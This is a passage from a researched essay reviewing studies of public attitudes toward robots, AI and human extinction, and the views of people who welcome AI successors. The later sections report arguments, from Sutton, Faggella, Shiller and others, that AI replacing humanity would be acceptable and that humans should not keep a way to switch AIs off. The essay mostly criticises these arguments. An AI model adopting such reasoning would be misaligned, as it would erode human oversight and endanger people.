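The effect on support for research is less certain. Among people who heard that robots outperform humans, those who saw the android supported research 0.73 points less than those who saw the humanoid, while among people who did not hear this, those who saw the android supported it 0.73 points more. Both differences are of borderline statistical significance, and the evidence for the second is almost as strong as the evidence for the first.

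Realistic threat was also more strongly linked to opposition to research: its correlation with support was −0.45, compared with −0.30 for identity threat. A rough calculation from the published correlations suggests that, among people who saw the same danger to jobs and safety, identity threat had almost no link with support.

In *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017), Americans watched a video of robots doing various tasks and learned either that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, or that they could only obey. Those who saw the autonomous robots perceived greater realistic and identity threats from robots in general, had more negative attitudes toward them, and were more opposed to robotics research. Both perceived threats helped explain these differences in attitudes and opposition, but realistic threat was often the stronger factor.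 Disobedience makes a machine both more dangerous and more like a person, so the experiment cannot separate reactions to the danger from reactions to the likeness.

### Machines that seem to feel

In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, until they look almost but not quite human and become unsettling. He called this drop in liking the uncanny valley. *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind* (Stein and Ohler, 2017) tested whether an apparent mind can unsettle people even when the machine's appearance stays the same.

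In one experiment, 92 participants wore virtual reality headsets and watched two digital characters, a man and a woman, talk in a plaza. According to ZME Science, the characters were tired from the heat, and the man sympathised with the woman's annoyance at a friend who was late. Everyone saw the same recording, but the researchers told each of four groups something different about it: that either humans or computers controlled the characters, and that the conversation was either scripted or spontaneous. Those who believed computers were talking spontaneously found the scene the most eerie, although they rated the characters as no more humanlike or attractive than the other groups did.

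Only about 23 people received each explanation, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment also measured eeriness, not fear for human identity. Stein thinks the participants may have felt their uniqueness was under threat, but they could also have worried about a computer that nobody was directing. The appearance of emotion may be enough to cause this unease, even in people who don't believe the machine is conscious.

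The photograph studies suggest the opposite. Ferrari and colleagues found that participants attributed more feeling to androids than to other robots, but this did not explain why they thought androids more damaging. Müller and colleagues likewise found that robots' appearance explained the blurring of the human-machine boundary better than their apparent minds did. However, photographs are a weak test of reactions to machine minds. The Italian participants rated even the androids' capacity to feel at an average of only 2.4 out of 7.

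Grundke's doctoral dissertation reported two experiments, with 335 and 536 participants, in which people found it eerie for robots to read human thoughts. They were less averse to robots that read emotions, as people routinely do. Humans cannot read minds, so a robot's similarity to humans cannot fully explain the unease. Another possible explanation is that people want to keep their thoughts private.

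Stein and MacDorman's *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits* (2024) extends the argument to AI such as ChatGPT. It suggests that Western societies may be especially sensitive because Abrahamic religions have long placed humans at the top of creation. But in a Japanese study that Ferrari and colleagues describe, people also judged androids a greater threat than humanoids to humans and their identity.

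More recent experiments with AI characters use different designs from the earlier ones, and their results are mixed. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026), 193 university students held a short, scripted counselling session with an AI counsellor that looked like either a machine or a human. The counsellor disclosed nothing about itself, a little, or deep emotions of its own. Students felt closest to the machine-like counsellor when it disclosed a little, and less close when it disclosed deep emotions. With the human-like counsellor, their ratings generally rose as it disclosed more.

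If people mainly disliked the blurring of boundaries, a counsellor that both looked human and spoke of deep feelings should have fared worst. Students also saw the machine-like counsellor as less human when it disclosed deep emotions than when it disclosed a little. They may have objected to the mismatch between its looks and its words, or thought the emotions were fake.

Human traits can even make people more willing to work with AI. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* (Yan, 2026) reported six studies with 1,128 Chinese participants. In one, participants were more willing to work with an "intelligent collaboration partner" called Archie than with a "collaboration tool" called HAP (4.37 versus 3.92 out of 7). Humanlike presentation increased willingness in four of the six studies, but in some of those four the more humanlike AI also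 sounded more capable.

Yan's last study used pictures of robots and found no overall difference, but participants who saw robots as a threat to human uniqueness were less willing to work with the more humanlike ones. They answered the questions about uniqueness last, so finding a robot unappealing may have caused the concern, rather than resulted from it. People may also like a humanlike assistant and still dread a world in which machines match humans at everything.

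The sense of threat might fade if people change their idea of what makes humans special. Ferrari and colleagues cite the argument that people stopped regarding chess as a typically human skill once machines could play it. Xu et al. (2025) proposed that people who see robots as able to act on their own may come to consider that ability less important to being human. Changing the definition in this way would become harder as machines acquired more abilities. People who no longer considered chess, reasoning or independence distinctively human might have to define humanity by feeling, or by having been born to human parents.

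### Why people would rather lose their job to a robot

A person's self-worth can suffer independently of their sense that humans are special. *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) examined how people feel about losing a job to a machine or to another person, using 11 scenario studies and surveys with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America.

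In the first scenarios in *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019), a company planned to replace its staff with either new employees or robots. When participants imagined watching this happen to others, 67% preferred human replacements, but only 40% did when they imagined losing their own job. Sadness, anger and frustration followed the same pattern.

People compare themselves with other people more than with machines. A worker who loses a job to a new colleague may conclude that the colleague is better, but losing it to a robot is less of a personal defeat. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) found that participants saw robots as a greater threat to their economic future, because their skills might become obsolete, but that the threat to self-worth from being replaced by a person outweighed this worry. Self-worth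 also mattered more when people thought about their own job than about someone else's.

Two further results support this explanation. Participants felt less threatened by human replacements who relied on technology such as AI, presumably because they were no longer comparing themselves only with another person. Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) reports that people who had recently become unemployed showed the same effects.

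The preference for being replaced by a robot rather than another worker does not show that people would rather have AI than other humans replace humanity. That preference depends on rivalry with the other worker, and future generations are not rivals in this way. Few parents feel diminished because their children will outlive them, so replacing those children with machines would not spare them any humiliation.

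The economic fear would also be much worse if machines replaced everyone. A worker who loses one job to a robot can retrain and look for another, but there would be no other jobs if machines did all the work. People would also see everyone else being replaced, and when Granulo and colleagues' participants considered other people losing their jobs, most preferred that humans, not robots, take over the work.

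The reversal might carry over to rivalry between countries, with citizens finding it less humiliating for AI to overtake their country than for a rival nation to do so. Granulo and colleagues did not test this, or reactions to the replacement of humanity. The original effect might also weaken if people compare themselves more with AI systems that write and converse than they did with the robots of 2019.

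### Work that people want humans to keep

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard asked 2,357 Americans which of 940 occupations they would let AI take over. The sample matched the US adult population on age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. Friis and Riley's working paper appeared in October 2025, and SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) describes the results.

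Given the AI available at the time, the public supported automating about 30% of the occupations studied. When the researchers described a future AI that outperformed humans at lower cost, the share rose to 58%. Support for using AI to assist workers rose only from about 94% to 96%. Riley and Friis conclude that much of the resistance to automation comes from doubts about what AI can do, not from principle.

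People remained ambivalent about automating the other 42% of occupations, including nuclear reactor operators, sports doctors and bakers. They felt strong moral repugnance at automating about 12%, including clergy, childcare workers, artists, athletes and funeral directors.

Riley thinks that respondents are using this list to mark out "what we as people, as a species, need to continue to do". That would fit an identity threat, since art and religion are often thought to make humans special. Concern about unemployment does not explain the list well. An accountant needs an income as much as an artist does, and people who mainly wanted to protect livelihoods would presumably worry most about occupations with many workers, not about funeral directors.

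People may instead want a human involved for more specific reasons. Spectators at a footrace care about what a human body can achieve, so a faster machine would not improve the race. Mourners may want someone who understands grief. In the six studies reported in *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni found that people prefer human labour more strongly when a product has symbolic value. A customer could want a handmade wedding ring without having a view on the future of the species.

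Support for automating 58% of occupations, considered one at a time, also does not imply support for a world in which machines do most of the work. A person can accept automated accounting because accountants could find other jobs, but object if those jobs disappeared too. The survey did not ask people about their own occupation, and Riley warns that they may become less comfortable once automation affects them.

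### Expecting people to lose human abilities

Humans could also become less distinctive by losing abilities they now have. In July 2025, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) at Elon University asked 1,005 American adults from a survey panel how AI would affect twelve human capacities over the next decade (margin of error 3.5 percentage points). For all twelve, more people expected a mostly negative effect than a mostly positive one. The table gives six of the results from Elon University's *Poll*.

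| Human capacity | Effect more negative | Effect more positive |
|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional intelligence | 55% | 9% |
| Thinking deeply about complex subjects | 53% | 14% |
| Empathy and moral judgement | 49% | 8% |
| Sense of individual agency | 49% | 11% |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | 43% | 17% |
| Identity, meaning and purpose in life | 42% | 9% |

Few people expected a mostly positive effect in any row, but more than half expected a mostly negative effect only for the first two capacities. When the center asked about changes to human traits overall, 41% expected good and bad in fairly equal measure, 25% expected mostly bad, 9% expected mostly good and 20% didn't know. Still, 52% thought the changes would be deep and meaningful or even revolutionary.

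People with more education were more likely to expect harm, although they are usually more optimistic about new technology. They may use AI more at work and notice its effects on their own thinking, or they may value the threatened abilities more. The survey does not distinguish between these explanations.

These answers are evidence that many Americans worry about gradual change in which nobody dies and no machine takes power. The questions covered only the period to 2035 and did not mention implants or gene editing, so the answers are not forecasts of a posthuman future. Someone who expects AI to weaken people's ability to think might welcome a brain implant that strengthened it, or see the implant as another way of depending on machines.

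## Stories of apocalypse and stories of posthuman progress

Few people have thought hard about human extinction, but nearly everyone knows stories about the end of the world. People may draw on those stories to fill in details that a survey question leaves open, such as who is to blame and whether anything good comes afterwards. A brain implant can appear in a story of decline, where people lose the ability to think for themselves, or in one of progress, where they overcome a limitation.

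### Three endings

The best-known apocalypse in the West is the Book of Revelation, the last book of the Christian Bible. In it, God sends war, famine and plagues that kill a large part of humanity. The dead then rise for judgement, the wicked go into a lake of fire, and the faithful live with God on a new Earth where nobody dies or mourns.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil tells a posthuman story in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which people merge with their machines and escape ageing and death, and intelligence then spreads until it has reorganised the matter of the universe. Alan Weisman's *The World Without Us* (2007) describes a peaceful Earth after everyone vanishes at once. The New York subway floods within days, and forest eventually covers the city.

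| | Revelation | *The Singularity Is Near* | *The World Without Us* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | God's judgement | Human invention | Left open |
| Victims | The wicked, and many others along the way | Ideally nobody | Everyone, though the book shows no deaths |
| Survivors | The faithful, including some who had died | People who merge with machines | Animals and plants |
| Moral lesson | Stay faithful, because justice is coming | Human limits are temporary, so overcome them | Nature can recover, so do it less harm |
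| What is left | A renewed Earth with humans who never die | Minds throughout the universe, few in human bodies | Forests, wildlife, plastic and bronze statues |

Only Weisman's story is about extinction without successors. Revelation ends with humans still on Earth, and Kurzweil describes a transformation. Weisman's ending may seem peaceful partly because he leaves out the dying. A book that described a plague killing everyone in a month could end with the same forests, but few readers would find it restful.

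Many apocalypse stories end with some survivors because total extinction would leave nobody to benefit from the lesson. Their survival also gives the suffering a purpose, since the disaster separates those who deserve the new world from those who don't, and the audience can hope to be among the saved. Matthew Billet, a psychologist who studies these beliefs, says in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that people who think they have a role in the apocalypse, and expect a utopia afterwards, can tolerate threats that distress others.

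Posthuman stories need a different device, because humanity as we know it disappears in them. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* points out that "the human condition" has traditionally meant lack and limit: painful birth, hard work and death. If being human means living with these limits, removing them ends the human condition, but the loss looks like a child growing up, which parents may feel as a loss without thinking that anyone has died.

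The comparison works because the child and the teenager are the same person. It fits gradual enhancement within one person's lifetime reasonably well, but it fits replacement badly, because no human grows into the AI systems that outlive humanity. Some writers respond by calling the machines our children. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, says that future AIs with human-level abilities will be "literally our descendants", and that natural selection favours instincts to side with one's descendants, however strange they are. But natural selection produced those instincts because descendants carry their ancestors' genes, which AI systems do not.

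### Who expects the world to end

*End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (Billet, White, Shariff and Norenzayan, 2026) is the most detailed study of beliefs about the end of the world. The researchers developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then surveyed 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) reports that 28.9% agreed that the world would end in their lifetime.

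People who expect "the end of the world" do not necessarily expect extinction, which may explain the apparent conflict with YouGov's finding that only 7% of Americans expect human extinction within 100 years. Billet told DW that some people mean the collapse of civilisation, some its transformation, possibly into a utopia, and some the destruction of the planet. The researchers recruited for religious variety, so their figure is not a precise estimate for the whole country, but it is in line with national polls. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) puts the share of Americans who think they are living in the end times at between 29% and 39%.

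The questionnaire measures five dimensions of belief. To see how each relates to people's responses to real dangers, the researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five kinds of risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological, which included AI. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of its harm they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support three extreme measures against it: spending 10% of US GDP, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order. The table combines results from Petrova (2026), *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, and UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now*.

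| Dimension | What it measures | How people who score high respond to risks |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon the end will come | See them as more severe; support extreme measures more |
| Human cause | Whether people will bring it about | See them as more severe; support extreme measures more |
| Divine cause | Whether God or another supernatural force will | Support extreme measures less |
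| Personal control | How much influence they have over it | Support extreme measures more |
| Emotional valence | Whether the end will ultimately be good | Tolerate more risk; support extreme measures more |

People who expect the world to end soon generally do not give up on the future. Those who believe the outcome is up to God are less willing to act, which makes sense if they think nobody can or should prevent the end.

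It is harder to explain why people who think the end will be good also support extreme measures to avert global risks. The researchers found this puzzling, and the link remained after they accounted for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. It may arise because the measures included martial law and overthrowing the government, which are upheavals in themselves and may appeal to someone who expects a better world to follow a collapse. If so, the link should be stronger for overthrowing the government than for spending money.

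Evangelical Protestants and Muslims were the most likely to see the end of the world as both divine and good. Nonreligious participants scored very low on both, but agreed with the other groups that humans play a part in the fate of the species. Younger people generally held stronger end-of-world beliefs than older people, except among evangelicals and Muslims.

According to StudyFinds, these beliefs accounted for about 15% of the differences in how severe people thought the risks were, and 16% of the differences in how much risk they would tolerate. That is a lot for a survey of this kind, but people's views of risk could instead shape their beliefs about the end. Someone who already thinks nuclear war is a grave danger has a reason to conclude that the end is near and that humans will cause it. The researchers tested the link to risk only in the United States, although UBC Psychology's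 *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* notes that Canadians think about the end along the same dimensions.

People can view the end of the world positively without being open to AI successors. A Christian who looks forward to the events in Revelation expects God to restore human beings, and might see a planet of machines as the opposite of what was promised. Billet and colleagues asked people whether the end would be good, but none of their five dimensions covers who would be there afterwards.

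### Cold successors and kind ones

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", combines an apocalypse with a replacement. Oppressed robots rebel and kill every human except one. At the end, two robots show that they love and would die for each other, and the last man sends them out as a new Adam and Eve. Without that scene the play would be only a catastrophe, so Čapek evidently thought that the successors' character could make their future more hopeful.

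Psychologists have found something similar in how people judge future human societies. *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) reports eight studies with 595 participants in total. Participants imagined a society in 2050 where climate change had been averted, abortion laws had been relaxed, marijuana was legal, or a religious group had become more powerful. They rated how that society would differ from today's in crime, inequality, education and technology, and how its people would differ in warmth, competence, morality and values. The researchers compared these ratings with what participants supported in the present, such as action on climate change or voting for a Muslim politician.

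People favoured a change more if they thought it would make people warmer and more moral, a combination the researchers called benevolence. This was the only expectation that predicted support in every context once the researchers took the others into account. Expected technological progress mattered for climate change and expected crime for marijuana, but neither did so consistently, according to Raw Story's *Scientists find visions of a benevolent future society motivate reform* (2013).

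These results are correlations from small studies, averaging about 74 people each. People who already want marijuana to be legal may describe a legal future as kinder to justify their view. But more recent work is consistent with them. *Collective future thinking in cultural dynamics* (2025), a review of research in many countries, concludes that people often expect humanity to become more capable but communities to become less close. They are also more willing to support efforts they think will bring communities closer.

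Suppose two machine civilisations could follow humanity. In one, the machines solve every problem in physics and settle the galaxy, but they treat each other as equipment and switch off any that become inefficient. In the other, they know less but look after their damaged members, keep their promises and tend the graves of the people who built them. If the findings of Bain and colleagues extend to machines, most people would prefer the kinder civilisation, and the other's scientific achievements would do little to change their minds.

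That is an inference, because Bain and colleagues asked only about human societies, and it could be wrong for several reasons. Participants could picture themselves or their children living in 2050, so they had a personal interest in kind neighbours. No human would be there to benefit from the kindness of machines that came after us. People may also regard a machine's kindness as imitation, since in experiments they rate even perfectly humanlike AI as barely conscious. And a machine with real warmth would be harder to tell apart from a person, which could increase the threat to human distinctiveness.

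Machines that came to power by killing eight billion people could hardly seem benevolent, however well they treated each other. People may therefore find kind successors believable only if humanity dies out from some other cause, or if humans survive and the machines care for them.

The preference for warmth may also differ between countries. A 2023 study by Fernando and colleagues found that some people's ideal society was completely transformed by science and put little emphasis on everyone being good and honest. This ideal was more common in China and Australia than in Britain and the United States. People in some countries might therefore be less repelled by successors that are brilliant but cold.

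### How Americans imagine a world with sentient AI

*World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) analysed what 2,401 American adults expected from a future with widespread sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel happiness and suffering. Participants answered in 2021 or 2023, in samples that matched the census on age, gender, ethnicity, income, education and region. They rated six statements from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much").

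| In this future world, to what extent… | Average |
|---|---|
| do people use AIs as subjects in scientific and medical research? | 3.43 |
| do people exploit AIs for their labour? | 3.25 |
| is it important to reduce the share of sentient AIs that are unhappy? | 3.05 |
| is the welfare of AIs an important social issue? | 2.94 |
| is advocacy for AI rights necessary? | 2.93 |
| do people treat AIs cruelly? | 2.79 |

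The averages are all close to the midpoint of 3. Participants expected sentient AIs to be put to use, much as farm and laboratory animals are now, more than they expected open cruelty. Some may have chosen middling answers because they had no clear picture of a world with sentient AIs. The survey did not describe one, so one participant might have imagined android companions and another a program with no body.

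Political liberals, people who saw more of a mind in present-day AI, and people who tended to see human traits in machines gave higher ratings to all six statements. They expected sentient AIs to suffer more and thought their welfare would matter more. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that seeing a mind in something leads people to think about what it might go through. People who felt more threatened by AI expected somewhat more cruelty and saw less need to defend AI rights.

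In all six statements, the AIs are at the mercy of humans. The reverse happens in *The Terminator*, where an AI becomes self-aware and starts a war against humanity, but the survey gave participants no chance to describe such a war. It also did not ask whether sentient AIs would be kind, which research by Bain and colleagues suggests could matter a great deal. The survey's researchers mention friendly AI companions as a possible topic for future surveys.

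The answers may still be some evidence of how attractive this future is. Bain and colleagues found that people care about the character of future human beings, and a society that exploits creatures it knows can suffer is neither warm nor moral. Some people might therefore reject a future with sentient AI because of what they expect humans to become in it, even if they don't fear the machines.

### A shared revolt against humanity?

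Weisman's forests and Kurzweil's thinking universe have little in common except that ordinary humans are no longer in charge. The poet and critic Adam Kirsch thinks this similarity is important. His book *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023) and a related Atlantic essay, *The People Cheering for Humanity's End*, describe two groups of thinkers who want nothing to do with each other but both believe that humanity's reign is ending and that we should welcome this.

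Kirsch calls the first group Anthropocene antihumanists, after the Anthropocene, the period in which humans have become the main force shaping the Earth's surface. They think humans have done so much damage that the planet would be better off without them, or at least without industrial civilisation. He includes David Benatar, who looks forward to a world without people. The second group, the transhumanists, admires the science and technology that the antihumanists blame.

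In Kirsch's account, antihumanists think the universe can have meaning without anyone to observe it, while transhumanists think it would be pointless without minds, though these need not be human. Transhumanists therefore fear that humanity will go extinct before it produces its successors, whereas antihumanists have no reason to want extinction delayed.

Kirsch argues that the appeal of sacrifice unites the two groups. In City Journal's *New Human Sacrifice*, he compares this sacrifice to monks giving up wealth or sex to show their devotion to something higher. As traditional religion declines, people look elsewhere for a purpose, and both groups can answer that humanity's purpose is to make way for something better. Kirsch says he is exploring these ideas and arguing neither for nor against them. Commonweal quotes his suggestion that the two groups "could converge on an ideal of extinction",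 with wiser virtual beings taking humanity's place.

The alliance between antihumanists and transhumanists seems unlikely to last. Some transhumanists hope to turn all the accessible matter in the universe into computing material, including every forest the antihumanists wanted to save. A transhumanist would also see Weisman's quiet Earth as a tragic waste.

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade who is sympathetic to transhumanism, rejects the comparison in *The penalty of Adams* (2026). He argues that new forms of life need not wipe out the old ones. Bacteria still thrive two billion years after more complex cells evolved, and birds and lizards flourished alongside mammals. Posthumans could likewise live beside ordinary humans. Even if ordinary humans eventually disappeared, their values, knowledge and creativity could survive in whatever followed.

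Ćirković also points out that a society can reverse its experiments with enhancement, whereas extinction rules out every later choice. He pictures the three positions as a triangle, with humanism and transhumanism close together and antihumanism far from both. He adds that most transhumanists do not think human extinction is necessary or desirable. *A World Beyond Us*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, also suggests that Kirsch exaggerates how much antihumanists and transhumanists have in common, because transhumanists need not share the antihumanist condemnation of humanity's moral record.

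Ćirković is right that a future with successors differs greatly from one without them, but his biological examples only show that coexistence is possible. Many species have died out after a more capable competitor arrived, and humans caused many of those extinctions. His point about choice is also weaker than it looks, because if AI systems took over, humans would lose the power to choose as completely as if they had died out, even though the AI systems would still be making choices.

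The distances in his triangle depend partly on definitions. Ćirković counts as transhumanist any view that the human condition is not fixed and that knowledge can improve it. That definition would include most people who support vaccination, so it puts transhumanism close to humanism. Kirsch concentrates on writers who can imagine humanity's disappearance calmly, which makes transhumanism look closer to antihumanism. Ćirković also quotes with approval Hanson's argument that AIs are our descendants and that we should not fight them for being strange. People who accept that argument have less reason to object if AIs eventually replace humans, and they are the transhumanists Kirsch has in mind.

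Both authors write about intellectuals, so their dispute is little evidence of what the public thinks. Researchers could test Kirsch's claim by asking the same people to rate a world that has returned to nature and a world of AI successors. If both views are part of a single revolt against humanity, people who welcome one world should be more likely than average to welcome the other. The samples would need to be very large, because so few people say that extinction would be good.

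### Whether stories and warnings change minds

Science fiction fans approve of mind uploading more than other people do, but that link does not show that the stories persuaded them. The survey by Pauketat and colleagues has the same problem. People with more exposure to AI were more likely to expect that AI welfare would be an important issue, but someone with the highest possible exposure would score only about half a point higher on the five-point scale than someone with none. The exposure measure also combined using AI devices with reading or watching anything about robots and AI, from films to journal articles, so it cannot isolate the effect of fiction.

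Experiments give better evidence, because the researchers decide who gets which message. Several show that a short text or video can change people's answers. Reading about a utopian future made people more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, and watching an android claim that robots could outperform humans made them feel more threatened by robots. Pauketat and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Syropoulos and colleagues in which prompts to imagine the long-term future increased support for laws to protect people living more than 1,000 years from now.

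These experiments did not test ordinary fiction. Participants in the utopia experiment, for example, answered with the text fresh in their minds. A novel or film could be more persuasive because it has a plot, characters and hours of the audience's attention, or less persuasive because people know it is made up and see many others with different messages.

Research on climate change suggests that hopeful visions can motivate people. In a study by Bosone and colleagues, described by Pauketat and colleagues, people who saw a positive picture of a future with green technology felt more able to make a difference together and were more willing to act. The evidence on frightening visions is more mixed, because fear can make people want to prevent a disaster but can also make them reject the warning.

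How people react to a warning depends partly on what they already believe. *It's the end of the world and I feel fine* (2016) reports five studies of reactions to predictions that humanity will end. In two of them, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant than others to an article making this prediction, presumably because they expected to outlast the disaster. In the other three, thinking about symbolic immortality, such as living on through one's work or family, made believers in the soul more resistant to scientific evidence of humanity's end, perhaps because people can only be remembered if others survive. But the same abstract describes belief in a soul as protection against the threat. People may also react differently to an article that explains how to prevent the end of humanity than to one that only predicts it.

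Billet has warned that dread of a climate apocalypse reduces young people's motivation to tackle climate change. His own survey offers little support for this, since people who expected the world to end soon were more willing to back drastic action. But dread could increase support for government measures while making people less willing to change their own lives, which takes more effort.

ChatGPT was released to great publicity between the two rounds of the survey by Pauketat and colleagues, yet they found no reliable change in any of the six forecasts. Since late 2022, however, Americans have become more likely to name AI as a possible cause of human extinction. News coverage, experts' warnings, films and people's own use of AI could all have contributed, and the polls cannot separate their effects.

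To test how fiction affects these attitudes, researchers could randomly assign people to watch *The Terminator*, a film with a friendly AI, or a film with no AI. A month later, they would ask all the participants about AI and the future of humanity in a survey that seemed unrelated. The most informative participants would be people who would never choose to watch a film about robots, because their existing interest could not explain a change in their answers.

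## People who welcome AI successors, and what the public thinks of their plans

A few prominent scientists and technologists say they could accept AI taking humanity's place, and some want to help it happen. A larger group expects or favours a handover, in which humans live on but AI directs their future. Critics often attack both groups together, although a person may support a handover because they fear extinction.

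### What the advocates say

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compared AIs to children and asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked if he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton answered that he saw nothing sacred in human DNA and that most species eventually go extinct. He thought humanity's end would be OK if humans were "holding the universe back".

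Sutton therefore accepts extinction on a condition, but he doesn't say who would decide whether it had been met. His comparison with children also omits that parents restrain a child who is about to hurt somebody, and that they give up control gradually, as the child shows good judgement. Much of the argument about controlling AI concerns what to do before anyone knows whether it has good judgement.

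Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises events about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended one in New York in September 2025 and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told the audience that consciousness is like a flame and humanity is the torch now carrying it. He did not want to tie morality forever to "23 chromosomes", and he saw no good reason to stop an AI that could carry the flame further and feel kinds of bliss humans cannot imagine.

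Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, founded effective accelerationism (e/acc) in 2022. He calls it a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive toward more intelligent systems, and has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Having no allegiance to human bodies removes one reason to protect humans, though it does not mean wanting them gone. Verdon's stated ideal also differs from Faggella's, because a machine civilisation that felt nothing would continue the growth of intelligence but would not preserve Faggella's flame.

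The views of Google co-founder Larry Page are known only secondhand. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Page making a passionate case for digital life as a "natural and desirable" stage in the evolution of the cosmos, which people would be wrong to restrain. Page also reportedly accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for siding with humans. Vox dates that exchange to 2015, while Slashdot dates the conversation in the book to 2017, the year the book came out. Neither account shows whether Page would accept human extinction, or whether he thinks the same today.

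Musk has since made remarks that sound closer to Page's position. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes him calling humanity a "biological bootloader" that would have succeeded if superintelligence went on to reach other stars. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. But Musk also said he founded Neuralink, his brain-implant company, to help humanity merge with AI, so it is unclear which future he prefers.

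### The case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller made an unusually direct argument for replacement in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He claims that if we can give future generations a much better world with comparatively little sacrifice, we have a strong moral reason to do it. He also assumes that people will soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits they choose. Those beings could have better lives than humans, but they would need the resources that humans now use. Shiller concludes that we should engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to them.

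Most people accept a duty to future generations when they think of their grandchildren. It is less obvious that we owe anything to machines that will exist only if we build them, since nobody is harmed if we don't. Shiller's defenders can answer with an argument from Parfit. A major climate policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two it will have changed which people exist. The people who enjoy the better climate would not have been born under the worse policy, yet we still have a reason to choose the better one. By the same reasoning, the fact that the machines don't exist yet should not count against them. The cases still differ in that both populations in the climate example are human.

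The assumption about technology is doubtful for now. Developers cannot simply specify an AI system's character; they train it on examples and rewards, then test the result. They would also need to know that the machines were conscious, because otherwise there might be nobody whose life was going well. Shiller does not claim that this technology already exists, so these doubts don't refute his argument. But the argument gives nobody a reason to act until they are settled, especially since nobody could correct a mistake after humans had died out.

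Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, rather than coming from "some cosmic vantage point", and that humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good reply to anyone who says that the universe wants more intelligence. It works less well against Shiller's claim that artificial beings could have better lives, because a happy machine's life would be valuable to the machine. To reject his conclusion, Samuel also needs to show that it is permissible for humans to give more weight to what is valuable to them than to what would be valuable to their possible successors.

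Advocates of replacement call that favouritism unjust. According to the Wall Street Journal essay, they hold that biological consciousness is worth no more than digital consciousness, because flesh and silicon are only different materials for minds to run on. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told its author that some AI researchers regard loyalty to humans as a "mind virus". He has also heard complaints at AI conferences that having children makes people too committed to their own species.

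Even if a digital mind and a human mind are worth the same, it does not follow that one may replace the other. Parents would not swap their child for an equally valuable one, or even a happier one. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued more generally that we have reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists even when we could replace it with something somewhat better. A defender of humanity can therefore grant that machines might matter as much as we do and still oppose being replaced by them. The weakness of this argument is that people have also used loyalty to their own kind to excuse terrible treatment of outsiders. Such loyalty is a more convincing reason not to create a rival than to mistreat one that already exists.

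Shiller's argument also depends on humans and machines competing for the same resources. On a crowded Earth they might, but machines do not need air, food or a mild climate, and could settle places where humans cannot live. If machines could use the rest of the solar system, the resources that humans use would do little to limit the number of good machine lives. The argument would then support creating artificial beings, but not human extinction.

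Finally, the harm to living people would have to be small. That rules out killing them, but perhaps not a gradual decline in which people stop having children. Scheffler's infertile world suggests that even this would do great harm, because many human activities would become pointless if nobody came after us. Shiller could reply that machines would succeed us, as Danaher proposes, but no experiment has tested whether that would comfort people.

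Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks arguments of this kind are dangerous because they persuade utilitarians at AI companies. In *Suicidal Compassion*, he warns that these utilitarians imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. But even a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible has strong reasons to avoid an irreversible gamble on machines that may feel nothing.

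### Whom the label leaves out

Over drinks after Faggella's event, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in AI. A biologist at the same table wanted humans to merge with AI, and expected only a select group to do so. Ordinary humans might disappear under either the replacement the researcher described or the transformation the biologist wanted.

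Torres argues that the term "AI successionism" hides people like the biologist, and that journalists who write only about successionists give readers the impression that everyone else in Silicon Valley wants *Homo sapiens* to continue. Many who reject AI successionism do so because they want to become the successors themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds.

One of Torres's examples is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has argued that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines. Another is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that medical progress might greatly lengthen human life and allow radical changes to human biology. Amodei also wrote that digital human minds might one day help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", but that they carry risks.

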